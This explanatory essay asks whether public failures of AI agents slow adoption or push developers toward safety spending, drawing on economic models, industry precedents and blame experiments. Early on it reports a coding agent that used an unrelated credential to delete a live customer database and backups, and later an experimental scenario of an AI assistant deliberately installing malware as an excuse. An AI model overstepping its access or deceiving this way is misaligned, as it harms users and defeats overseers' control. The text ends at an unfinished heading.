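# Do public failures of AI agents slow their adoption, and do they make developers spend more on safety?

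## How a public failure could change what developers spend on safety

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as driving a car, placing trades, running code or changing files, whereas a chatbot only answers. Companies now use agents on streets, in financial markets and in offices, and some of these agents have failed publicly. Some people who study AI expect customers, investors and courts to respond to such failures by pushing developers towards safer products, while others expect the news to pass without much effect.

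One such failure happened on 24 April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, was using a coding agent on a test copy of its product. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a login problem, found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the live customer database in nine seconds and seemed to delete the backups too. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the episode in a post on X that got 6.5 million views, according to Notebookcheck. Railway recovered the data within days.

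Whether people used coding agents less after this failure is a separate question from whether any of the companies involved gained a reason to make its next system safer. A company may improve a product that nobody has stopped using, or change nothing after customers leave.

A public failure is a harmful or embarrassing act by an automated system that the press or social media report widely. Adoption means actual use, measured in rides, users, trades, deployments or revenue. It differs from the trust in AI that people report in surveys, which can fall while use rises. Autonomy granted is how much an agent may do without a person's approval. It can fall while adoption rises, for instance when a firm buys more agents but makes each of them ask before deleting anything.

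After a failure, a company can do safety work, which is spending or design changes that make the next failure less likely or less harmful. It can also respond with publicity, meaning spending or statements that change how people see the failure without reducing the risk. Railway did some safety work. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions sent by programs. The same blog post reassured customers and advertised Railway's own agent, so one document can belong to both safety work and publicity.

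### From the failure to the safety budget

For a failure to raise a developer's safety budget, several things have to happen in order, and any of them can fail to happen. The failure becomes public, and people who hear of it think worse of the product. Some of them act on that opinion, with customers leaving, investors holding back capital or regulators refusing permits. The developer itself loses money as a result, and its managers come to expect that another failure would be expensive. Finally, the managers conclude that prevention is a good way to avoid that expense.

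This process can fail at the first step, because many failures never become public. Crane wanted attention, and wrote of such incidents, "We will not be the last unless this gets airtime." A company afraid of alarming its customers might have repaired the damage quietly. In other cases, no victim knows whom to blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

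Publicity then has to change what people believe about the right company. At least three companies besides PocketOS had a part in the PocketOS deletion. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model and pointed out that Railway let a single call wipe a storage volume without confirmation. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* put much of the blame on PocketOS. It argues that the PocketOS team had switched off protections such as Cursor's request for human approval each time the agent uses an outside tool that isn't on the user's approved list. A reader who accepts this argument learns something about PocketOS but very little about Cursor or Anthropic.

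A public failure can also damage the reputation or sales of companies that did not cause it. This spillover is likely where outsiders cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that outsiders are often badly placed to check what AI developers say about themselves. It gave the example of air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions behind it, and a manufacturer's publicity campaign about safety would not be enough. Spillover weakens each company's incentive to spend on safety, because a careful company can lose customers over its rivals' accidents, and its rivals share the benefit of its care.

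People who think worse of a product may still keep it. On Railway's customer forum, sungkhum linked to Crane's post in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* and asked whether the company would fix the weaknesses Crane described. Another user had already added an extra layer of backup. Neither spoke of leaving. Complaints like these can prompt a supplier to act even if adoption doesn't fall. A supplier may also respond by limiting what agents can do on their own. Railway's documentation describes a command for deleting stored files that won't run when an AI agent calls it, so a human has to run it. Under that rule, customers can use agents as much as before, but the agents can do less. Developers may also care about their reputation among potential employees, since Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect a good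 safety reputation to help a developer attract talented staff.

Even when customers do leave, the loss may fall on a company that could not have prevented the failure. For most AI products, one company trains the model and others build on it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a single provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms. In the main version, only those firms lose reputation or face regulatory penalties when the model misbehaves. The provider is affected indirectly, because a safer model lets it negotiate higher fees. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it captures only part of the value of its safety work. The results are similar in an extension that makes the provider liable for accidents. The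 analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic replies or bad advice, not catastrophes.

A developer that expects failures to cost it more may still not raise its safety budget, because managers can choose a different remedy. A publicity response may be cheaper than safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In the PocketOS case, the quickest change came from the host, Railway. Days after the deletion, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described Railway's new safeguards and added that the outlet had seen nothing from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in it. Silence in the first week is weak evidence about what either company did later.

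### A model of the safety budget

A small model shows how large the developer's own loss has to be before safety spending pays. A firm chooses its yearly safety spending *s* to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

*s* + *p(s)*·*L*

*L* is the firm's own loss from a public failure, and *p(s)* is the chance of one during the year. Suppose that this chance falls with spending as follows:

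*p(s)* = *p0*·exp(−*ks*)

Here *p0* is the chance of a failure if the firm spends nothing on safety, and *k* measures how quickly spending reduces that chance. Spending has diminishing returns because if some amount halves the risk, spending that amount again only halves the risk that remains.

One more dollar of safety spending costs a dollar and reduces the expected loss by *k*·*p0*·*L*·exp(−*ks*) dollars. The firm should go on spending until the two are equal, which gives

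*s* = (1/*k*)·ln(*k*·*p0*·*L*)

If *k*·*p0*·*L* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the best choice is to spend nothing.

The idea comes from computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb asked how much a firm should pay to protect its data, given how vulnerable the data are and what a breach would cost. One of the risk curves they proposed is a power law. Tsoy's model also uses a power law, instead of the exponential used here, but Tsoy took it from research on how AI models improve with more training data.

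The table uses invented numbers to show the best spending for three values of the loss. In it, *p0* is 0.2, a one-in-five chance of a public failure each year, and *k* is 0.05 per $1 million, which means that roughly every $14 million spent halves the risk.

| Loss counted | Size of loss | Best yearly safety spending | Remaining yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own loss | $200 million | about $14 million | 0.10 |
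| Losses to everyone, including the firm | $1 billion | about $46 million | 0.02 |
| The firm's own loss after publicity work | $100 million | zero | 0.20 |

A firm that stands to lose $200 million spends about $14 million on safety, which halves its risk. If other people would lose a further $800 million, society would want the firm to spend about $46 million, but the firm has no reason to count those further losses, which economists call externalities.

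If a good publicity department can halve the firm's loss, to $100 million, safety spending drops to zero and the risk goes back to one in five. The expected yearly loss to everyone else doubles, from $80 million to $160 million. The firm is better off by about $14 million a year before it pays for the publicity, so it would be willing to move its entire safety budget into publicity. Real firms will rarely be so exactly at the threshold, but the example shows that publicity and safety spending can be substitutes, and that a developer who gets better at handling scandals may have less reason to prevent them.

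Even a firm that bears every loss itself will not spend as much as it can on safety. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later explanation of Gordon and Loeb's work, gives their best-known result: for two broad classes of risk curve, the optimal spending is at most about 37% of the expected loss. The same limit applies to the exponential curve. The firm in the first row faces an expected loss of $40 million a year without safety work and spends about 35% of that amount on safety.

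In the model, a firm also spends on safety because of the failures it expects. A past failure changes the budget only if it changes the firm's estimate of *p0*, *k* or *L*, and the budget can then rise or fall. If managers expected a scandal to cost $200 million and a rival's scandal costs only $100 million, they learn that they were spending too much on safety. A mild public reaction could therefore make the next system less safe. If the reaction is about what managers expected, the budget stays the same, but fear of bad publicity may still have been keeping it higher than it would otherwise have been.

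The formula assumes that managers know the odds, but nobody has good figures for how often a new kind of agent will fail or how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. It also puts no upper limit on *L*. A small company cannot lose more than it owns, so a start-up's own loss may be far smaller than the damage it could do.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

It is hard to measure how a public failure affects a company because nobody can observe the same company without the failure. In June 2026, less than two months after the PocketOS deletion, the rocket and AI company SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B*). SpaceX had already floated a purchase at that price by 22 April, two days before the deletion. The failure did not stop the deal, but the sale is little evidence of whether some customers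 left. For listed companies, researchers can do somewhat better with an event study, which estimates the effect of news from the abnormal return, the gap between a share's actual return and the return expected without the news.

Fast growth also hides losses. Cursor's annualised revenue reached $500 million in May 2025 and $1 billion by October, according to Fortune (2026). *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles* (Çelebi, 2026) reported that it had passed $2 billion by early March 2026, after doubling in three months. If a company growing at that pace lost a tenth of its revenue to a scandal, it would still report growth of 80% for the quarter, and anyone reading the total would conclude that the scandal had done no harm. Totals also combine different kinds of customer. Corporate buyers made up 60% of Cursor's revenue by early March 2026, so many individual programmers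 could have left without much effect on the total.

Researchers can study only the failures that someone reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news coverage. Its entry on this case, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", although Railway got the data back. A similar deletion at a company whose founder kept quiet would have no entry. Reported failures are probably more dramatic than the rest and may involve better-known products, so the reaction to them is a poor guide to what an ordinary failure costs. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked developers to share more information about incidents, partly to improve public understanding of how AI systems go wrong.

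Safety budgets are even harder to observe than failures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. Delaney and colleagues used an indirect measure, counting 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. This count excludes unpublished work and does not show how much any of the research cost.

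A rise in safety work after a public failure may also have other causes. Delaney and colleagues list regulation and usefulness, alongside reputation, as reasons for a company to do safety research. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so a developer would pay for it even without a scandal.

Sometimes a company says outright why it made a change. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces the 48-hour delay and says the company made the change after seeing an AI agent delete a production database. This is about as direct as evidence on the question gets. But the change probably cost little, since the dashboard already had the same protection, and it was made by the company that stored the data. The changelog doesn't mention the maker of the agent or the maker of the model.

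## Four views on whether public failures discipline developers

People who study or run AI companies disagree about what happens to a developer after a public failure. Some expect customers and investors to punish it, which would make safety profitable. Others think customers want the products too much to leave. A third group expects developers to answer criticism with publicity, and a fourth thinks failures do a developer little harm until a regulator, a court or an insurer acts.

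### Customers and investors punish failure

The argument for this view comes from economics and predates AI agents. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would keep a promise about quality if no court could enforce it. In their model, buyers cannot check quality before they pay, but they tell one another what they received. A firm that sells poor goods at the price of good ones makes a one-off gain and then loses every customer who pays for quality.

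Losing customers hurts only a firm that makes a profit on them. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm gives up nothing when buyers leave, and in the model it always cheats. Customers who want quality therefore have to pay more than it costs to produce. Suppose a firm earns a profit *h* every year from honest sales and could earn *g* in a single year by cheating. At an interest rate *r*, it stays honest if

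*g*/*h* < (1 + *r*)/*r*

At 5% interest the right-hand side is 21, so a firm that earns $10 million a year honestly would keep its promise unless cheating brought in more than $210 million.

Customers may learn something about a developer when its coding agent deletes a database, even though the deletion is an accident and not fraud. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 study of the chemical industry, Barnett and King point out that an accident can reveal that managers chose to spend too little on safety systems.

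Anthropic's leaders make a similar argument about AI. In The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, Amodei rejects the idea that safety and revenue conflict: "It's actually really good for business to be safe." She told the students that most businesses don't want unsafe models and that Anthropic had delayed releasing its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way the company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. Delaney and colleagues also expect a good safety reputation to bring in customers, and to limit the damage if a company's model is involved in a major incident.

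Anthropic sells safety as part of its product, so its leaders' statements are weak evidence that customers pay for safety. The economic argument also requires buyers to know which firm let them down and to remember it. After the PocketOS deletion, buyers could blame at least four firms. Klein and Leffler note that cheating is more profitable when customers forget it or when new customers who haven't heard about it keep arriving. AI companies gain new customers quickly, though the same growth gives them more future profit to lose.

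### Demand outruns failure

On this view, customers may dislike a failure but keep paying because the product saves them so much work. Developers feel that slowing down is too risky. In the safety-budget model, the firm's own loss *L* is small, so managers have little reason to spend on safety.

Anthropic's filings give this view some support. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to speed up the building of better AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On his reading, Anthropic will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Daniela Amodei also acknowledged a growing tension over how fast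 to deploy more capable models.

The website The State of AI describes Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and then quit. Coxon called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

Under Klein and Leffler's inequality, a race would weaken the incentive because a company that expects rivals to overtake it soon puts little value on profits several years away, as if it faced a high interest rate. At an interest rate of 25%, the right-hand side falls from 21 to 5, and the firm with $10 million of honest profit would cheat for anything over $50 million.

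The two parts of this view are in tension, however. A developer with a close rival has more to lose by delaying a release, but its unhappy customers can also switch to that rival. Customers who can't do without coding agents may still be able to do without a particular one. The view is therefore most convincing about demand for AI as a whole. It applies to a single company only if something else keeps customers from leaving, such as the difficulty of switching or a belief that every rival is just as risky.

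### Backlash buys appearances

Critics of corporate ethics programmes call commitments "ethics-washing" when a company makes them mainly to look responsible or to keep regulators away. Public anger can lead companies to make many such commitments. If outsiders can't tell safety work from publicity, a developer gets the same credit for either and will choose the cheaper one. The State of AI makes a version of this argument about Anthropic, describing its warnings about existential risk as a cheap way to stand out from competitors. The article adds that warnings in a prospectus are different, because the company can be liable for what it tells investors.

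The chemical industry is a detailed test case for the argument. On 3 December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and their trade association spent millions on advertising to humanise the industry. Critics noted that no outside auditor checked whether members followed the programme's rules.

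Michael Lenox, a business scholar, compared about 1,500 chemical companies, taking account of plant size and product type. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, had reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that self-regulation is hard to maintain unless someone can punish members who break the rules.

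Yet investors seem to have been reassured. Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, and measured the abnormal returns of other firms in the industry over the five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered those firms' share prices by about 0.3%, although only about 4% of the observations come from that period. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1%, and after the programme began there was almost none. Barnett and King suggest that the programme's members had learned to reassure people both before and after an accident.

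This is what we would expect if the ethics-washing argument were right, but it doesn't prove the reassurance was empty. Lenox measured pollution, not accidents, and the industry also improved its emergency-response centre after Bhopal. A member could have become better at handling a chemical fire while its routine emissions fell slowly.

Klein and Leffler would argue that publicity can sometimes support quality. They treat advertising as a kind of deposit that a firm loses if its reputation collapses, so customers can take heavy advertising as a sign that the firm has a lot to lose. This reasoning applies to a brand that a company builds before anything goes wrong, but not to a campaign that only reduces the company's losses from failures.

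Much therefore depends on whether outsiders can check developers' safety work. Barnett and King list four conditions for a safety badge to be informative: careless firms must find it too expensive to earn, careful firms must gain from having it, someone independent must verify it, and customers must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to anyone other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. Without such information, developers may favor the safety work that people can see. Delaney and colleagues observe that training on human ratings makes a chatbot less likely to embarrass its maker with an offensive reply. Such training belongs to the category that made up 39% of the safety papers they counted. They found no papers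 on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, and did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study those dangers.

### Only regulators, courts and insurers make failure expensive

A regulator can stop a company from selling its products even if customers still want them. In June 2026 the US government issued an order against Anthropic's models. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such orders have a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI might now think twice before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue. The order shows how much power a government has over a developer's income. But it was not a response to an accident like the one at PocketOS, so it doesn't show how often governments will use that power after a failure.

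Penalties can also change the behaviour of companies that did nothing wrong. *Motivating Management* (2005) describes research on how American industrial firms comply with environmental law. Most of the managers surveyed said that hearing about legal sanctions against other firms had led them to review, and often strengthen, their own environmental programmes. They took the news as a reminder to check their own compliance and as reassurance that competitors who cheated would probably be caught.

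That reassurance matters in a race, because a developer that fears losing business to a careless rival can do more safety work if it expects the law to catch the rival. A legal minimum also makes reputation a more effective check, since a firm gains less from cutting quality when the law limits how far it can go. But the managers were describing their own conduct, and they worked under environmental rules that had been in force for years.

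Officials and insurers sometimes penalize a whole industry, so a careful company gains little from its care. Barnett and King recall that the US government could not establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. After Bhopal, insurers became reluctant to cover almost anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

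### When the public blames the whole industry

Customers can make the same mistake. Economists speak of collective reputation when people judge a member of a group partly by what other members have done. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published in a journal in 1996) was the first to model the idea formally. Its groups consist of individuals, such as a country's officials or a firm's workers. Others see each person's record only imperfectly, so they also rely on the group's past. No member would have a reason to protect the group's name if individual conduct were invisible, and the name wouldn't matter if that conduct were fully visible.

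In this model, a single bad period can do permanent damage. Members who behaved badly have less reputation left to protect, so they keep behaving badly. Newcomers face suspicion whatever they do, so honesty earns them too little and they behave badly too. A brief crackdown does not undo the harm, though Tirole offers this as an example, not a general law. If AI developers share a reputation this way, a careful start-up that enters the market after a run of scandals could have less reason to stay careful than one that entered earlier.

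Later scholars applied the idea to competing firms, where it leads to too little spending on safety because each firm bears only part of the loss its failure causes. Suppose a failure costs the AI industry $1 billion in lost sales, and the public blames five similar developers equally. The one that failed loses $200 million. In the safety-budget model, with the same invented figures as before, it spends about $14 million a year on safety, although the five together would be best off if each spent $46 million. With ten developers, each would lose $100 million and spend nothing on safety.

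Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, proved a more general result while studying Washington apples, which growers sell under a shared name. Buyers cannot trace a bad apple to its grower, and they learn about average quality only after a delay. When quality settles down, it satisfies

*p′(R)* = (1 + *rN*/*γ*)·*c′(q)*

The left side is the extra revenue each grower gets from a slightly better shared reputation *R*. *c′(q)* is the cost to a grower of slightly better quality *q*, *N* is the number of growers, *r* is the interest rate and *γ* is the speed at which buyers learn. With an interest rate of 5% and a learning speed of 0.5 a year, the expression in brackets is 1.1 for a single grower and 2 for ten. The ten growers would stop improving their apples when another dollar spent by each would still eventually bring each of them two dollars.

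Winfree and McCluskey consider several remedies. If buyers can trace each product to its maker, the maker gets the full benefit of its own care. Growers could also agree on a minimum standard, or threaten to lower their own quality for a while if anyone cheats. That threat might work for apples, but it probably wouldn't improve AI safety, because developers would have to make their products more dangerous to carry it out.

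Shared blame is well documented in other industries. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more of its value than the company making the recall. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether people also carry distrust from one AI system to another.

Some economists doubt that shared reputations always weaken incentives. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Ory and Yu, 2016) models firms that sell under one brand. Each firm is tempted to rely on the others' efforts, but sharing a brand can still give it a stronger incentive to make an effort than it would have alone, for example when quality control is the main concern and the brand starts with a poor reputation.

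### How nuclear operators policed one another

Firms that suffer for one another's mistakes also have a reason to prevent those mistakes. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other American operators concluded that an accident at any plant would hurt them all, and within nine months they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". In *Hostages of Each Other*, a study that draws on more than a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed.

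INPO inspected and graded plants. StoneTurn (2011), a consultancy that reviewed the regulation of nuclear safety, summarises Rees's view of how the pressure worked. Once a year INPO gathered the top executives of all the operators and announced which plants had done well and which badly, a method Rees calls "management by embarrassment". When a plant's managers resisted, INPO went over their heads to the chief executive. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, it got the managers replaced.

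The public saw almost none of this. INPO fought in court for nine years to keep its reports secret, and the industry rejected a proposal from its own review group to name the best and worst plants. Customers therefore could not reward careful operators. The pressure came from other operators, who feared for their own plants.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to INPO. StoneTurn notes that operators also wanted to escape stricter government regulation, so the threat of regulation may partly explain the institute's strength. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much more credit to protest movements, new regulations and tougher enforcement, which it says Congress then weakened in the 1990s. In 1996 the watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing across at least 62 plants. The government's regulator had given the Davis-Besse plant in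 Ohio its top rating shortly before a near-disaster there in 2002.

In both the nuclear and chemical industries, companies shared the blame for one another's failures, but only the nuclear operators built an organisation that could get a plant manager removed. They also had less to lose by helping one another, since most were utilities with their own service areas and did not compete for customers. AI developers do compete, and sharing details of a safety problem could help a rival. Antitrust law is another obstacle because, according to Barnett and King, it prevents industry bodies in many sectors from controlling or punishing their members.

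Firms may not try to set common standards until the public distrusts all of them. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that they appeared in industries that citizens and governments considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

### Adoption and incentives can come apart

A failure can slow a whole industry without giving any firm a reason to be more careful than its rivals. After Three Mile Island, the shares of American electric utilities fell as a group, and by 2008 regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant, so even an operator with an excellent record could not build one. The accident did not cause all of this, because the industry had been declining since about 1971.

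The reverse can happen too. If a city suspends one robotaxi company's permit after a crash, its passengers may switch to a competitor. The number of robotaxi rides then hardly changes, but the suspended company loses all its income in that city, and its competitors see how much a crash can cost.

Each of the four views may also be right about a different market. A bank that answers to a regulator may drop a supplier after one serious error, while a student may keep using a chatbot that has repeatedly embarrassed its maker. The table shows what holders of each view would expect after a widely reported failure. Steady use is consistent with more than one view, so figures on rides or revenue can't show which is right without evidence of what developers changed.

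| View | Attitudes | Use | Share prices | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and investors punish failure | Trust falls most for the company that failed | Customers move to safer rivals | The failing company falls further than its rivals | Rises, even without new rules |
| Demand outruns failure | Trust may fall | Keeps growing | Little lasting change | Hardly changes |
| Backlash buys appearances | Trust falls, then recovers after a publicity response | Little lasting change | Recover once investors feel reassured | Mostly limited to what outsiders can see |
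| Only regulators, courts and insurers make failure expensive | Matter little unless they lead to official action | Falls where officials restrict the product | Fall on news of penalties more than on news of the failure | Rises after penalties, including at other companies |

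## Does news of one failure make people distrust other AI systems?

Experiments suggest that people who read about one AI system's failure tend to expect other AI systems to fail too, at least in the minutes after reading. They generalise less when a person fails. Other experiments have found that people judge a company less harshly when an algorithm made the mistake than when an employee did. If both findings held outside experiments, a careless developer would lose less from an AI failure than from a human error, and its competitors would lose more.

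### How far the distrust spreads

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung reported 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plans before collecting data. Participants read about a mistake in a public service, made by an algorithm in some versions and by a person in others. One story came from a real case in Arkansas, where the state cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. After reading it, participants rated how likely Kentucky was to make similar miscalculations, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.32 among those who had read about an algorithm and were rating a different algorithm, compared with 4.84 among those who had read about a person and were rating a different person.

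Gaps of about half a point also appeared in a representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology. Knowing more about AI did not seem to make people generalise less. In another experiment, high scorers on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms generalised as much as low scorers.

Longoni and colleagues think the reason is that people see algorithms as alike. Participants rated the algorithms that do such work around the country as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than the people who do it (4.46). Statistically, this belief accounted for 0.48 of a 0.67-point gap in expected failure. When the researchers told some participants that each state used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common, expected failure for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 that participants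 gave a person. A general dislike of algorithms would not explain why this information lowered expected failure so much.

Every participant in these experiments read about a failure. Without a group that read no bad news, we can't tell how much the news lowered opinions and how much of the suspicion was already there. In several experiments, the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate, so that participants would start with the same expectations of algorithms and people, but participants may not have applied that figure equally to both.

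*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) did include a comparison group. In its first experiment, 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally, again from 1 to 7. The misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human ones. Distrust spread in both cases, and somewhat further among chatbots, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

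The difference was clearer in the second experiment, which had 684 participants. This time the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". One AI's misconduct raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while one human's misconduct barely changed the rating for all humans, from 4.05 to 4.15. Participants who read about the AI's misconduct also thought AIs were less deserving of moral concern.

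Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but even after reading about a treacherous AI, participants rated AIs less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than humans (4.15). People have also known other humans all their lives, so they learn little from one more bad example. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people don't yet have enough experience of AI to hold stable opinions about it. If so, the spillover should shrink as people get to know several systems and learn how they differ.

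Generalising from one failure is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues consider it unwarranted for government algorithms, which agencies either build themselves or buy from different contractors. But many AI agents run on the same model. Someone who reads that Cursor deleted a database while running on Claude has some reason to worry about other coding products that run on Claude, and much less reason to worry about a self-driving car.

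### When people forgive the company

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, asked what people think of the company that made the mistake. In a preliminary study with 403 participants, some read that a fictional investment firm had lost its customers' money through an error by an algorithm or a manager. Others read only that the firm used algorithms, or employees, to reduce its clients' risks. The firm's average rating was 5.55 when it used algorithms and 4.55 when an algorithm had made an error, a drop of 1 point. It was 5.31 when the firm used employees and 3.63 when a manager had made an error, a drop of about 1.7 points.

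Eight other experiments supported this result, and some measured behaviour as well as opinions. In one, 157 participants could give part of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through an electronics retailer. The retailer had just apologised for a fundraising advertisement that called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus". Participants gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

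Srinivasan and Abi attribute this leniency to how people judge an algorithm's mental abilities. Participants who read about a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles judged an algorithm less able than the company's employees to plan, think and tell right from wrong. They therefore held it less responsible for the defect, which partly explained why they judged the company less harshly. This is an odd reason for leniency towards the company, because people there chose to rely on the algorithm.

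The leniency disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human. The table shows the average ratings of the organisation at fault in four of the experiments. Higher numbers mean a better opinion.

| What went wrong | After an algorithm's error | After a person's error |
|---|---|---|
| Investment losses, algorithm without a name | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses, algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
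| Offensive posts on Twitter, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter, algorithm that learns from data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions, error over test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, error in judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Unsuitable clothes, customer not involved in the choice | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Unsuitable clothes, chosen together with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

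People were more lenient toward a company when an algorithm made the error than when a person did, but not if the algorithm had a name, could learn or talked with the customer. The result reversed in admissions, where people were harsher on a university that had let an algorithm misjudge applicants' personalities than on one whose staff had done so.

Today's AI agents have most of these features at once. Claude, for example, has a human name, learned from data and takes instructions in conversation, and customers often use it for tasks that call for judgement. The experiments did not combine these features, so they can't show how people would react to such a product. But its developer should probably not count on the leniency that people showed towards a nameless algorithm in 2021.

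Julian De Freitas, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, gives managers a similar warning in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (2025), which lists five reactions to AI failures. People tend to blame the AI first, and one failure makes them lose trust in other AI systems. They blame a company more if it overstated what its product could do, and they judge an AI with human features more harshly. They are also outraged when a company has programmed an AI to favour some groups of people over others. The article's examples include an accident involving a Cruise driverless car, and Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system.

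A developer could follow much of this advice without making its product any safer. Removing a product's human name, for example, reduces the damage from a scandal but doesn't make one less likely. More modest advertising might improve safety, because customers who know a product's limits may rely on it less and so have fewer accidents.

### Blame for car crashes

In experiments about cars, people often blame automation more than human drivers. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes a study of crashes in which a human was supervising a partly automated car. Participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. Participants took the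 difficulty of the situation into account for both but blamed the automated vehicle more, whether the situation was harder for a machine or for a human.

Other researchers have found the opposite. Longoni and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which people thought it more permissible for an automated car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 participants read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

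The severity of the harm may explain part of the disagreement. In an experiment by Hong, also described by Manoli and colleagues, 248 participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and how much they blamed it depended partly on how badly the victim was hurt. Srinivasan and Abi's participants read about lost money, a defective part and offensive posts, but not about deaths. People might therefore forgive a company for an algorithm that wastes its customers' money but still be angry about one that kills someone.

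A developer's incentives also depend on whether people blame the company. Anger at "the AI" does a firm little harm if nobody connects the AI with its maker. The study of partly automated cars is more worrying for developers because its participants blamed the manufacturer as well as the machine.

### Forgiving one company and doubting the rest

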